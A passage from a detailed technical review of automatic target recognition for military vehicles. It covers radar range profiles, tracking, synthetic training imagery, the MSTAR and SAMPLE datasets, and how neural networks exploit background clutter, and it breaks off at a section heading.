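| Vehicle on a turntable | Experimenters know the exact angle and can repeat it | No engine vibration, road or traffic |
| Radar images of parked vehicles | Many vehicles, recorded by an airborne radar | No moving parts, and a known angle |
| Vehicles driving on roads | Includes the effects of real motion | Hard to know the exact angle and position |

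Kempf and colleagues' turntable tests used two-dimensional images, and the most detailed public results on profiles come from images of parked vehicles.

To convert an image into profiles, Ressler and colleagues first separated the vehicle's pixels from the surrounding ground, to imitate Doppler processing. They then reversed the last step of image formation, which combines echoes from slightly different directions. Each image produced 101 profiles spread over about 3.5 degrees.

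The conversion probably makes recognition easier. Ressler and colleagues warned that the profiles lacked the effects of rotating parts, vibration, movement between range cells and changing reflections from the ground. On a moving tank, the bottom of each track is still while the top moves forward at twice the tank's speed, so some of the echo has a different Doppler shift from the hull's. The software also received a vehicle cleanly separated from the ground, whereas a slow vehicle's echo may overlap with the ground's.

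The vehicles in the MSTAR images also had an unusually high signal-to-noise ratio. Nguyen and colleagues put it at about 35 decibels, while a radar searching for moving vehicles typically gets about 15. The 20-decibel difference is a factor of 100, so a radar matching MSTAR's quality everywhere would have to cover far less ground or revisit it much less often.

### What one profile could show

Nguyen's team at Lincoln Laboratory tested a recognizer on profiles degraded to 20 decibels. They built templates for six vehicle types from images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees. The test images, taken at 15 degrees, showed 44 vehicles, including variants of the six types and 17 other types that the recognizer was supposed to reject.

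The team expected the recognizer to identify the six vehicle types correctly about 80% of the time at 1-meter resolution and 90% at 0.5 meters if it did not have to reject other vehicles. Vehicles of similar size made the task much harder, and accuracy on the six types fell significantly when the recognizer had to reject other vehicles.

Signal processing recovered some of the loss. The sharpening technique from Lincoln's earlier work on images had helped at 35 decibels but not at 20. A newer version improved correct identification by about 10% on average at 1-meter resolution, roughly as much as doubling the resolution did.

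The recognizer did better when it had to find only a Scud missile launcher, which is more than ten meters long and much longer than a tank. The main confuser was the M978, an American fuel truck of similar length. The team tested the launcher recognizer with and without a template for that truck, then repeated the test without the views near broadside:

| Recognizer | Launchers recognized | Other vehicles rejected |
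|---|---|---|
| Launcher template only | 80% | 80% |
| With fuel truck template | 80% | 90% |
| Launcher template only, no side views | 90% | 93% |
| With fuel truck template, no side views | 90% | 97% |

The best result excluded views within 30 degrees of broadside, which make up a third of all directions, so it doesn't apply to a launcher driving across the radar's view. Even a 97% rejection rate would produce about 30 false reports among 1,000 other vehicles, if they resembled those in the test. Ordinary traffic might be easier to reject, since most cars are much shorter than a launcher, but highways also carry many long trucks that the team hadn't tested.

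### Combining several looks

A radar that tracks a moving vehicle can record a series of profiles, each from a slightly different angle. Levin and Kay wrote that one profile was generally not enough to classify a vehicle reliably and that correctly combining several could improve accuracy dramatically.

The usual method is Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each type after every look:

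New probability = (old probability × likelihood of this match score) ÷ (the same product, summed over all types)

If the software starts with no preference between a T-72 and an M109 howitzer, and each look fits the T-72 twice as well, the odds for the T-72 are 2 to 1 after one look and 1,024 to 1 after ten. If two of the ten looks instead fit the howitzer twice as well, the odds are still 64 to 1 for the T-72.

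Ressler and colleagues tested this method on nine types of military vehicle, removing each type from the library in turn and treating it as unknown. SHARP's original method averaged the match scores from all the looks, so an uninformative look counted as much as one that clearly separated the types. Bayes' rule gives more weight to a look that fits one type well and the others badly.

The threshold was set so that, after ten looks, the recognizer named 90% of the vehicles in its library, rightly or wrongly. At that setting, the original method also named 32% of the vehicles outside the library, and Bayes' rule cut this to 8%. But with three looks or fewer, the original method did better when the recognizer had to name most vehicles, because converting each score into a probability added noise that averaged out only over more looks.

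The test conditions favored the method. The vehicles were parked, and the templates and test profiles came from separate radar passes at the same depression angle over what were apparently the same vehicles. The method also depends on each look being independent evidence. A small turn can produce a new pattern of bright and dark peaks, but a T-72 carrying fuel drums will differ in every look from a template made without them, so combining ten looks may make the software more confident in the wrong answer.

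Collecting looks also takes time. In the test of SHARP's original method, the looks were five degrees apart. If the vehicle drives along a straight road 30 kilometers away, an aircraft passing at 200 meters a second needs about 13 seconds to change its view by five degrees, and nearly two minutes to collect ten looks. A winding road shortens that time but makes it harder to know which way the vehicle is facing.

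### Following the right vehicle

During those two minutes, the radar has to keep track of which vehicle is which. It may look at each stretch of road only every few seconds, and two trucks may pass each other between looks. If the tracker confuses them, the software will combine profiles from both trucks.

Nguyen and colleagues used the profiles for tracking as well as recognition. They compared each new profile with the last one from the same track, and counted a poor match as evidence that the tracker had switched vehicles. In their test, the vehicles' movements came from satellite-positioning records made in 1999, when DARPA had vehicles drive around Patuxent River Naval Air Station in Maryland. The team simulated the radar's detections, one every five seconds, and attached profiles made from MSTAR images.

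In a test with an M1 tank and an M109 howitzer on a straight road, the tracker had 130 detections that it could have assigned to the wrong vehicle. It got 27 wrong using only position and speed, and 12 wrong when it also used the profiles. If the errors were independent, the profiles would raise the chance of assigning ten such detections correctly in a row from about 10% to 38%.

In another test, the two vehicles approached an intersection from different roads and turned away from each other. A tracker that assumed straight-line motion correctly identified which vehicle was which only 20% of the time. When it also used the recognizer's running estimate of each vehicle's type, it was right every time. The benefit depended on how certain those estimates were before the vehicles met, so the method would help less if they met soon after the radar began tracking them.

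When the team tracked a single M109 howitzer, the recognizer identified it correctly in 74% of scans and labeled it an unknown vehicle in the rest. Many of the errors occurred when the howitzer was turning or nearly stopped, because the tracker estimated its direction from its motion. Supplying the true direction raised the score to 83%, so better tracking could eliminate some of the errors, but not all.

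Sullivan and colleagues estimated each vehicle's direction from a road map instead of relying on the tracker. Their software moved each detection to the nearest road and assumed that the vehicle was driving along it. This worked better, but the software could choose the wrong road near an intersection, and it couldn't help with a vehicle driving across a field.

They also planned a version that would store each vehicle's profiles during the mission and compare later profiles with them. This would avoid errors caused by differences between the vehicle and a library template, but the software would need over 300 evenly spaced profiles to cover every direction, even at one depression angle. The software would recognize a previously recorded vehicle without necessarily identifying its type, which would still be useful if an analyst had identified the vehicle while it was parked.

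### Vehicles on real roads

Radar can form a two-dimensional image of a turning vehicle through inverse synthetic aperture radar, the technique used with turntables. Nguyen and colleagues show an image of a Scud launcher driving around a 50-meter-radius arc and turning at 9.8 degrees a second, which works out to about 31 kilometers an hour. At that rate, it turns through the three degrees needed for one-foot resolution in about 0.3 seconds. The image closely resembles a conventional radar image of the same launcher.

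One image of a vehicle on a known arc doesn't show how often the method would work in traffic. The team expected an operator to use a road map to predict when a vehicle would turn, then give it extra radar time. They also compared such images of the launcher with images of an M60 tank, and the match scores separated the two reasonably well. A launcher is much longer than a tank, however, and the team thought this might explain most of the separation in a similar comparison of conventional radar images.

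DARPA later paid for more suitable measurements through its Moving Target Feature Phenomenology program. In an MIT master's thesis, O'Brien (2004) used profiles from the program to extend Lincoln's tracking software, but the result was still a simulation tool. Some programs also still focused more on tracking than on recognition. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists, the first phase of DARPA's program for attacking moving vehicles tested tracking with simulated targets, and the goal was to locate a vehicle to within ten meters.

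None of these published experiments measured how often a recognizer correctly named vehicles in ordinary traffic that included vehicles not on its list, without help from simulated detections. The services may have run such tests and kept the results classified, but DARPA's later plans suggest that the problem was still unsolved. In 2020 it invited proposals for a program called Moving Target Recognition, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Detection and imaging of moving ground targets with synthetic aperture radar*. Contractors would first fly radars over instrumented moving vehicles and try to detect, locate and image them, including slow ones whose echoes overlap with the ground's. DARPA planned to start developing recognition software only if that succeeded.

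## Could synthetic images replace field data?

Synthetic images could replace only part of the field data developers needed. In Army comparisons, recognizers found about as many vehicles in synthetic infrared images as in real ones, but their false alarm rates could differ greatly. Radar recognizers trained only on synthetic images scored from 48% to about 94% on real ones, and the highest scores came from tests that favored the simulation.

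### Why developers wanted synthetic images

Ratches and colleagues explained in 1997 that no theory could predict a recognizer's performance from its design, so testers had to run it on images that covered the conditions it would face. Covering 10 vehicles in infrared from 72 directions, in four seasons, at four times of day and against five kinds of background would take 57,600 images, even without varying the weather, adding camouflage or firing a tank's gun to heat the barrel. Ratches and colleagues wrote that cost had forced the Army to use synthetic scenes for its most demanding needs, such as high-resolution video from several sensors, covering all vehicles in all places and weather.

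Secrecy was another reason, and it also kept many academics out of the research. Ratches wrote in 2011 that infrared images of military targets were typically classified, so the field had to make do with algorithms developed on civilian vehicles on American highways. An unclassified collection of more than 300 gigabytes had become available for several hundred dollars, but it covered only one scenario.

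Simulation also makes scoring easier, because the software places every vehicle in the scene and so has the exact ground truth. After a field test, staff have to mark the vehicles' positions in the images, which can be tedious even with modern software.

### Scale models, computed heat and predicted echoes

Some synthetic images are photographs of physical models, such as the Army's terrain board. Savakis and George (1994), in *Infrared target simulation environment for pattern recognition applications*, used larger models, at a scale of 1:24, with electrical circuits inside to control their temperatures. At that scale a seven-meter tank is 29 centimeters long, and from 42 meters away it looks as big as a real tank at one kilometer. A real camera can film such a model, so the images contain real camera noise, but researchers still have to decide how warm each part should be.

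Other infrared images come entirely from software. An abstract published by SPIE, an engineering society for optics, describes an Army program that simulated airborne cameras for finding mines. It worked in roughly this order:

1. It traced lines of sight from the camera to the scene and obtained the radiation arriving along each one from other programs.
2. It blurred the image as the lens and detectors would, and added the effects of the atmosphere.
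3. It converted the result into detector voltages, added random noise and rounded the voltages to digital values.

The Army's night vision laboratory had its own scene generator, Paint the Night. *Comparison of ID performance using real and synthetic imagery* describes an experiment in which trained observers identified vehicles in real thermal images and in Paint the Night images based on the same sensors' measured characteristics.

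Software simulates a radar image by tracing rays as they bounce between the surfaces of a geometric model, then adding up the echoes. MSTAR's recognizer predicted signatures during its search, while other systems are trained on simulated images made in advance. A model of a tank doesn't include the ground around it, so developers have to simulate the ground separately or take it from real images.

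### Similar detection, different false alarms

The Army's two main findings on synthetic infrared images seem to disagree. In 1997 Ratches and colleagues reported that several experiments had shown "statistically identical" performance on terrain-board images and equivalent thermal images. *Performance of an automatic target recognizer algorithm* (Walters, Hoover and Ratches, 2000) compared a recognizer's performance on real images and two versions of synthetic ones. Ratches summarized the result in 2011.

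| | Experiments reported in 1997 | Experiment published in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | Hand-painted terrain board, filmed by a television camera | Two versions of synthetic imagery |
| What was tested | Not specified by type of recognizer | One algorithm |
| Detection | "Statistically identical" performance | "Quite comparable" |
| False alarms | Not reported separately | "Much different" |

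Ratches gave no figures for either comparison. He also didn't say whether the synthetic images of 2000 had produced more or fewer false alarms than the real ones, so a tester couldn't use his summary to correct a score.

The findings may not conflict. The 1997 review listed the targets and their range, thermal condition and arrangement as things the experimenters had matched. It didn't mention matching the rocks and trees, or specify whether "performance" included false alarms.

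Results can also be "statistically identical" despite a large difference if the test is small. Suppose a recognizer finds 40 of 50 vehicles in real images and 35 of 50 on the board. The gap is 10 percentage points, but with samples this small it would have to be about 17 points to be statistically significant. A drop from 20 false alarms to 12 would not be significant either, even though it is a 40% reduction.

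Ratches suggested that the false alarm rates differed because of the synthetic backgrounds, which evidently contained different target-like regions from real ones. Detection depends mainly on how the target looks, and a modeler can study a tank closely. The hardest parts of a scene to model are the most unusual patches of ground, and false alarms depend on those.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a recognizer reports any patch brighter than 120, and that vehicles average 130 with a standard deviation of 5. It will find about 98% of them. If patches of real ground average 100, also with a standard deviation of 5, about 32 in a million will cause a false alarm. If the simulated ground is slightly too smooth, with a standard deviation of 4, the figure falls to 0.3 in a million. The simulated test would give the right detection rate but only about one-hundredth of the right false alarm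 rate.

Ratches also warned that simulated noise could differ significantly from a sensor's true noise. If the noise in each pixel is independent, averaging over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels reduces the noise tenfold. But if a camera's noise comes in horizontal streaks, so that all ten pixels in a row share the same error, averaging reduces it only about threefold. A simulation without the streaks would make the patch averages too uniform.

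### How realistic does a scene have to be?

Engineers had usually validated a synthetic scene by looking at it or by comparing it with a real image pixel by pixel. Neither method shows whether a particular weapon would behave the same way with the synthetic scene as with the real one. In the SPIE abstracts, researchers working on munitions that find targets with thermal sensors took another approach. They paired real and synthetic scenes, one set with low clutter and one with high, ran several targeting algorithms on them, and checked whether the results matched.

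The realism required of synthetic images depended on the algorithm and the clutter. Heavy clutter required a closer match between synthetic and real scenes. This limited the usefulness of simulation, because false alarms in heavy clutter were the main weakness of infrared recognizers.

The Army's Waterways Experiment Station avoided the problem by simulating only the munition and its sensor. It ran simulated flights over real thermal images of several test sites that contained no targets, so every detection was a false alarm. The researchers then located each false alarm on aerial photographs taken at the same time and identified the terrain feature that caused it. They could repeat the flight with another algorithm, or over images from a different time of day, without launching anything. But they could simulate flights only over places that someone had already photographed.

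### Training on synthetic infrared images

The Army Research Laboratory, where Weber worked, created synthetic images of vehicles to train recognizers for places where it had little real data. According to abstracts published by SPIE, classifiers trained on synthetic images at first generally did worse on real images than classifiers trained on real ones. Some of the vehicle models worked much better than others, and the synthetic images were too similar to one another.

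Later experiments were more successful. The laboratory generated 80,000 synthetic images and selected two training sets from them, one of 7,000 and one of 8,000. Classifiers trained on these sets identified vehicles in real images as well as classifiers trained on real images did, and training on both synthetic and real images worked better than training on either alone.

The selection method makes this weaker evidence that synthetic images can replace real ones. The researchers kept a synthetic image only if classifiers trained on real images from the two sequestered test collections correctly identified both the vehicle and the direction it faced. If the same collection was used to select the synthetic images and then to test the resulting classifier, the test was easier than it appears. Even if the researchers used separate collections for selection and testing, they needed thousands of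 real images to find the useful synthetic ones.

Performance improved rapidly as synthetic images were added to the training set, then leveled off. Adding images unlike those in the test could reduce it. A developer who doesn't know what the real images will look like can't easily tell which synthetic ones to leave out.

### SAMPLE and its favorable conditions

To compare simulated and measured radar images, researchers needed both from the same viewpoints. In 2019 the Air Force Research Laboratory released 1,345 such pairs of vehicle images, called the Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE).

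SAMPLE's ten vehicle types include the M1 and M60 tanks and the M2 Bradley, so researchers can use it, unlike the public MSTAR images, to measure how often a recognizer mistakes an American tank for a Soviet one.

A common experiment trains a recognizer on 806 synthetic images from depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and tests it on 539 measured images from 17 degrees. *IRASNet* (2024) compares recognizers trained on synthetic data and lists scores of about 94% for an earlier one, AM-CNN. Guessing would score about 10%, so synthetic images look close to a full replacement for measured training images.

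But SAMPLE's designers had made the simulations unusually close to the measurements. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the designers used geometric models of the actual vehicles MSTAR imaged. They also shifted each measured image to center the vehicle exactly as in its synthetic partner. A recognizer in the field can't do this, because it has no synthetic image of the same vehicle from the same angle.

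SAMPLE also covers only viewing directions between 10 and 80 degrees, about a fifth of the full circle, which leaves out views from directly in front and from the side. It includes no variants of any type, so a recognizer can score well on it without being tested on a tank that differs from its model.

SAMPLE makes the task harder in one respect, because its simulated ground is a uniform rough surface. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that the brightness and speckle of this surface differ noticeably from those of measured ground. A recognizer that relies on the ground around the vehicle will therefore be tested on ground unlike what it was trained on.

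*IRASNet* is designed to reduce the influence of clutter on the recognizer's features. To test this, its developers cut vehicles and their shadows out of measured images and pasted them onto other measured backgrounds from MSTAR. They also varied the strength of the vehicle's echo relative to the ground's. This is a better test than the original pairs, because field images will also have backgrounds that weren't in the training set.

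### Filling the gaps between viewing angles

Banas and colleagues at the contractor KBR simulated 50 images of each of the ten MSTAR vehicle types, spread in clusters around the full circle. That is an average of about one image for every seven degrees, while SAMPLE's training set has more than one for every degree it covers. The team then tested a neural network on the 3,203 measured MSTAR images taken at 15 degrees.

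To fill the gaps between the simulated views, the team used an algorithm called basis pursuit denoising. For each vehicle, they used it to find an image with as few bright points as possible that was still consistent with the simulated echoes. From that image, they calculated what the radar would have received from each of 360 directions. This produced 3,600 additional images, all derived from the original 500.

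| Training images | Median share of measured images named correctly |
|---|---|
| 500 simulated images | 47.7% |
| Simulated and filled-in images together | 55.6% |
| Filled-in images first, then simulated images | 57.3% |

The best method gained 9.6 percentage points. It trained the network first on the filled-in images, which were plentiful but contained errors, and then on the simulated images with the earlier parts of the network held fixed. Banas and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and kept the number of training updates about the same in all of them, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

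The second method accounts for most of the improvement. The team also tried six versions of the third method, each with a different amount of the network kept fixed. The best version scored 57.3% on the test images, which is slightly inflated because it was chosen from six results. On average, it beat the simpler mixture by less than one standard deviation.

The algorithm can't supply information that the 50 simulated images lack. If a corner at the back of a T-62 is visible only from directions that none of the images cover, the algorithm leaves it out, because adding a bright point there would make the solution less sparse without improving the fit. This helps explain why even the best version misidentified more than four in ten vehicles. Banas and colleagues noted that other teams had scored higher with high-quality synthetic training data.

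They also removed most of the ground from each image before training by keeping the 500 brightest pixels and setting the rest to zero. At the MSTAR pixel spacing of 0.2 meters, a seven-meter tank covers about 610 pixels, so this could remove the darker parts of the tank too.

### Simulated vehicles on real ground

If vehicles are easier to simulate than landscapes, a developer can simulate the vehicles and use real backgrounds. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) describes radar detectors trained on simulated vehicles whose echoes were varied during training. The detectors reached almost 90% accuracy on real measurements. The researchers left synthetic backgrounds for future work.

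Pasting a vehicle into an image can leave traces around the vehicle's edges, and a detector might learn to find those instead of the vehicle. To check this, the researchers also pasted simulated houses and trees into real backgrounds, and assembled test images from patches of MSTAR images. They concluded that their detectors weren't relying on signs of pasting.

An accuracy of 90% doesn't give a false alarm rate, and even a 1% error rate on empty ground would mean hundreds of false alarms per square kilometer. The test images also came from the same radar program, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work with a different radar.

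In the 2020s, researchers were still working on the simulations. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses more than one simulator to produce training images, and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) aims to produce representative images quickly. It calls SAMPLE's conditions "very favorable" and unlikely to occur in operations, where real vehicles may differ significantly from the geometric models. The Air Force's munitions researchers raised the same concern in the undated list published by the Doolittle Institute. They wanted training methods that carried over from synthetic targets to real ones, and better measurements of how materials reflect radar and emit heat.

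The strongest argument for simulation is that it can produce variations nobody has measured. The public MSTAR images include only 11 individual T-72s, but a developer with a good model could simulate a thousand, each with different equipment and different hatch and turret positions. A recognizer trained on them might be better at identifying unfamiliar tanks, but testing this requires measured images of tanks that differ from the model.

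## Did neural networks learn the vehicles or the data set?

Neural networks learned some of both, and the usual test couldn't separate the two. In the 2010s, they brought scores on the public MSTAR images close to 100%. But when a researcher blacked out the vehicle in every image, a network could still name about three-quarters of the vehicles, because it could recognize each type from the ground around it. In newer radar data that covers several kinds of site, the best networks named about 96% of vehicles correctly at sites they had been trained on, but no network named more than about a third at new sites.

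### Scores with no room left

A template matcher compares pixels in a way its designer chose. A deep neural network passes the image through many layers of small filters, and training adjusts the numbers in those filters, often millions of numbers, until the network makes few mistakes on the training images. Those images don't come with marks showing which pixels belong to the vehicle, so the network can use any pattern that separates the vehicle types, such as the spacing of bright points on a hull or the texture of the grass.

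In the standard MSTAR experiment, eight networks scored between 92.8% and 98.2% on the test set in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). A modern network averaged 99.1%, or about 29 mistakes in the 3,203 test images, in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint. Networks that score 99.0% and 99.2% differ by about six images, so the test can hardly show which is better.

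The scores weren't always comparable either. Kechagias-Stamatis (2020), who surveyed recognizers tested on MSTAR, counted more than 17 versions of the standard experiment and more than 33 versions with changed conditions. Developers cropped the images differently, and they all had the test images in advance. Since scores had little room left to improve, researchers began to ask what in the images made the test so easy.

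### How the ground gives a vehicle away

Suppose a crew parks a BMP-2 on short, damp grass and a truck on tall, dry grass, and a radar images both at a depression angle of 17 degrees for training and 15 degrees for testing. Because the vehicles don't move between passes, each has the same grass around it in both sets of images, and a network can tell them apart by the grass. The legend of the tank-detecting network describes the same kind of fault, but researchers have measured this one.

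Li and colleagues pointed out that all the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but that the height, density and water content of the plants still affect the echo. They also compared the average brightness of each vehicle with that of the ground around it:

Signal-to-clutter ratio (in decibels) = 20 × log₁₀(vehicle brightness ÷ ground brightness)

A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a brightness ratio of 12 decibels. The ratio differed between vehicle types but stayed about the same in training and testing for each type, so it was a dependable clue to a vehicle's type. Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the link between ground and vehicle in MSTAR aren't public.

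Image processing can also leave information about the vehicle in the background. Software often scales each chip so that its brightest pixel takes the maximum value. Ground with a brightness of 10 then comes out half as bright beside a vehicle that peaks at 500 as beside one that peaks at 250. This difference remains if an experimenter blacks out the vehicle after scaling. Shaya avoided this by scaling each chip using only the pixels that remained visible.

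### Blacking out the vehicle

The problem predates deep learning. According to Shaya's review, Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using the ground, which was identical in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the ground alone, and it identified over 40% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

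Shaya repeated the test with a stronger network, training and testing it on chips with a square in the middle set to zero. Each experiment ran three times from different random starting points. At the MSTAR pixel spacing of 0.2 meters, the averages were:

| What the network saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| The whole chip, about 26 meters across | 99.1% |
| Everything outside a 12.8-meter square | 74.9% |
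| Everything outside a 19.2-meter square | 73.3% |
| Only the 12.8-meter square | 98.5% |

Removing the larger square left only a frame 3.2 meters wide around the edge of the chip. The score barely changed as the square grew, so the clue wasn't confined to the ground right next to the vehicle.

The frame may have included shadows of the tallest vehicles, though. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a point three meters high casts a shadow about 11 meters long, and the edge of the larger square is only 9.6 meters from the center. This probably doesn't account for most of the 73%, since many of the vehicles are too low to cast shadows that long.

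The "vehicle only" test in the last row of the table still included a good deal of ground, because a tank covers about 24.5 square meters, or 15% of the 12.8-meter square. Heiligers and Huizing's 2018 results, which Shaya also summarizes, are better evidence that the vehicle is enough. Their masks followed each vehicle's outline, and their network scored 97.2% on the vehicles alone and 77.0% on the shadows alone.

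A network can learn to recognize these vehicles from the vehicles themselves, and most of them from the surrounding ground alone. When the images include both, the 99% score doesn't show which the network used.

### How much of the answer comes from the ground?

Training on masked images shows what information the images contain. To find out what a particular network uses, researchers can train it on whole chips and alter only the test images. Shaya reports that when Belloni and colleagues did this in 2021, removing the ground cut the score from 98% to 33%, almost as far as removing the vehicle, which cut it to 27%. Some of that loss may come from the blank areas themselves, which were absent from the training images. A gentler test replaces the ground with ground from other images, which lowered accuracy to between 50% and 60% in work by Geng and colleagues.

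Li and colleagues quantified each region's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are regions of the image, and the payoff is the network's score for the correct type.

To see how it works, take only two regions, the vehicle and the ground. Suppose the score is 0 when both are hidden, 4 with only the ground visible, 6 with only the vehicle visible and 12 with both. The ground adds 4 if the experimenter uncovers it first and 6 if the vehicle is already visible, so its value is the average, 5. The vehicle adds 6 or 8, so its value is 7. The ground's share is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. Li and colleagues did the same with three regions: vehicle, shadow and ground. Four of their eight networks give an idea of the range:

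| Network | Adjustable numbers | Test score | Share from ground | Share from vehicle | Share from shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 million | 95.7% | 36% | 45% | 20% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 million | 97.2% | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 98.0% | 38% | 36% | 26% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 million | 98.2% | 50% | 27% | 23% |

The network with the best MSTAR test score also relied more than the others on the ground around the vehicle, so a developer who chose a network by that score would have picked the one most dependent on the background.

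Li and colleagues then tried to remove the brightness clue by adjusting the ground in each training image, so that the brightness ratio of vehicle to ground varied randomly within the same 3-decibel range for every vehicle type. The ground then contributed less to the networks' decisions, but the networks with the most parameters still relied on it, probably because the adjustment left the texture of the grass intact.

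### DARPA's TRACE program

While researchers were raising their MSTAR scores, DARPA's TRACE program was paying for a network that would work on an aircraft. The program's solicitation, *Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments* (2014), asked for proposals by late January 2015.

It was meant to solve a different problem from the one in the MSTAR experiment. Pilots who attacked mobile targets had to fly close enough to identify them by eye, within reach of air defenses. Radar could image the targets from much farther away, but DARPA considered the false alarm rate of both people and software "unacceptably high". An enemy could raise that rate further by using decoys and ordinary traffic. Existing recognizers also needed too much computing power for an aircraft, so the services either sent the images to a ground station or ran a much weaker version on board.

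Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA TRACE program using advanced algorithms, embedded computing for radar target recognition* (2015) lists three goals:

- recognition on aircraft with little electrical power to spare
- a low false alarm rate for targets in complex surroundings
- quick learning of new targets when measured training images are few or limited

Deep Learning Analytics won a $6 million contract in July 2015. The 42-month project was to end with a flight demonstration on parked vehicles, using radar images at one-foot resolution, the same resolution as MSTAR's. The company had a prototype nine months into the project, according to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Deep Learning Analytics Develops DARPA Deep Machine Learning Prototype* (2016). General Dynamics bought the company in March 2019.

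Little has been published about the outcome. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) requested $8.4 million for target recognition technology in fiscal year 2019, down from $23.8 million in 2017. The agency planned a flight demonstration in 2018 and more in 2019 to help transfer the technology to the services. DARPA didn't mention TRACE by name there, but the aims and dates match the program's. It now lists TRACE as complete but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. The flights may have gone well and the results may be classified, but outsiders can't compare them with the 2005 figures that Dougherty reported.

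A high MSTAR score would have been poor evidence for TRACE in any case, because the standard experiment contains no decoys or traffic.

According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson in 2021 described an experimental Air Force target recognizer that was trained on one sensor's angled views of a single missile, then given another sensor's near-vertical views of several missiles. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence in its answers was 90%.

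### New sites, sensors and angles

Simpson's example changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all at once, so it can't show which change caused the problem. A newer radar data set lets researchers test such changes more nearly one at a time. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), from China's National University of Defense Technology, used a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, a wood and a sandy area, and on bare soil. The radar recorded each scene at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, and in most scenes it used two frequency bands. The images have a resolution of about 0.12 to 0.15 meters, which is finer than MSTAR's. Liu and colleagues count 194,324 images, but this includes each one twice, in two coordinate systems.

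They tested ten networks, including SARATR-X, a foundation model from their own laboratory. A foundation model is a large network that learns general features before it is trained for a particular task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) first trained SARATR-X on 180,000 unlabeled radar images of various targets. The table compares it with ConvNeXt, which was first trained on ordinary photographs, and with the best of the ten networks in each test. Guessing would score 2.5%.

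| What changed between training and testing | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarization | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Viewing direction, from one-sixth of the circle to the rest | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and wood | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

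The test in the top row is nearly as favorable to the network as the MSTAR experiment. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations, and each became a separate image. If a random 70% of all images go into training, the chance that they include at least one of the other three images of a test view is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The network has therefore nearly always seen the same vehicle in training, in the same spot and from the same direction.

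Accuracy fell only modestly when the polarization or frequency band changed, partly because the sites stayed the same and the networks could still use the ground as a cue. Changing the radar and the site together would probably reduce accuracy more.

Shaya ran the blackout test on these images too, using an 80-pixel square around each vehicle. To keep the experiments small, he trained on only part of the data, which lowered the score on whole chips to 90.8%. With the vehicle removed, the network still got 63.3% right. He then repeated it for the change of scene:

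| What the network saw | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the ground | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

A typical vehicle's outline box filled about a third of the image square, so most of the square was ground. At a new site, this ground misled the network, and removing it raised the score by 8 points, a small part of the 74 points lost. The vehicles also look different in a city or a wood, where buildings block the radar and echoes from tall trees overlap the vehicles' own.

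Initial training on radar images didn't stop SARATR-X from relying on the ground. In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt scored about the same on whole chips, but with the vehicle removed SARATR-X did better, by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 on the newer data. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X may have learned a lot about the texture of terrain from its initial training, in which it filled in hidden parts of radar images. He didn't test this idea, and he tried only one training recipe for each network.

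### Gaps in the library of angles

Shaya also measured how quickly accuracy falls as the depression angle moves away from the training angles. He trained every network on 230 images per vehicle type, whether the images came from one angle or three. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. A network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees. Including images from 60 degrees, so that the training angles lay on both sides of the test angle, gave 71.3%. Replacing half of the 30-degree images with 15-degree ones cut the score to 63.9%.

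A more realistic library has most vehicles at most angles and lacks a few. To imitate this, Shaya withheld ten of the 40 types at the test angle and let the network train on the other 30 there. He then compared the ten types' scores with what they had been when no type had images at that angle:

| Distance to the nearest training angle | Score when all 40 types lack the test angle | Score of the ten types when only they lack it | Images of the ten types that got the name of one of the other 30 |
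|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

The missing types did worse when the rest of the library was fuller. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to associate steep views with the types it has seen from that angle. The other 30 types scored between 69% and 86%, so an operator would have reason to trust the network at that angle, but it would misidentify the missing types.

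In the public MSTAR images, only four of the ten vehicle types appear at depression angles of 30 or 45 degrees. A developer who trained a classifier on every available image could expect it to mislabel steep views of the other six types as one of those four.

As a precaution, Shaya proposes having software compare the aircraft's known depression angle with the nearest stored angle for each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

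### Would more varied data close the gap?

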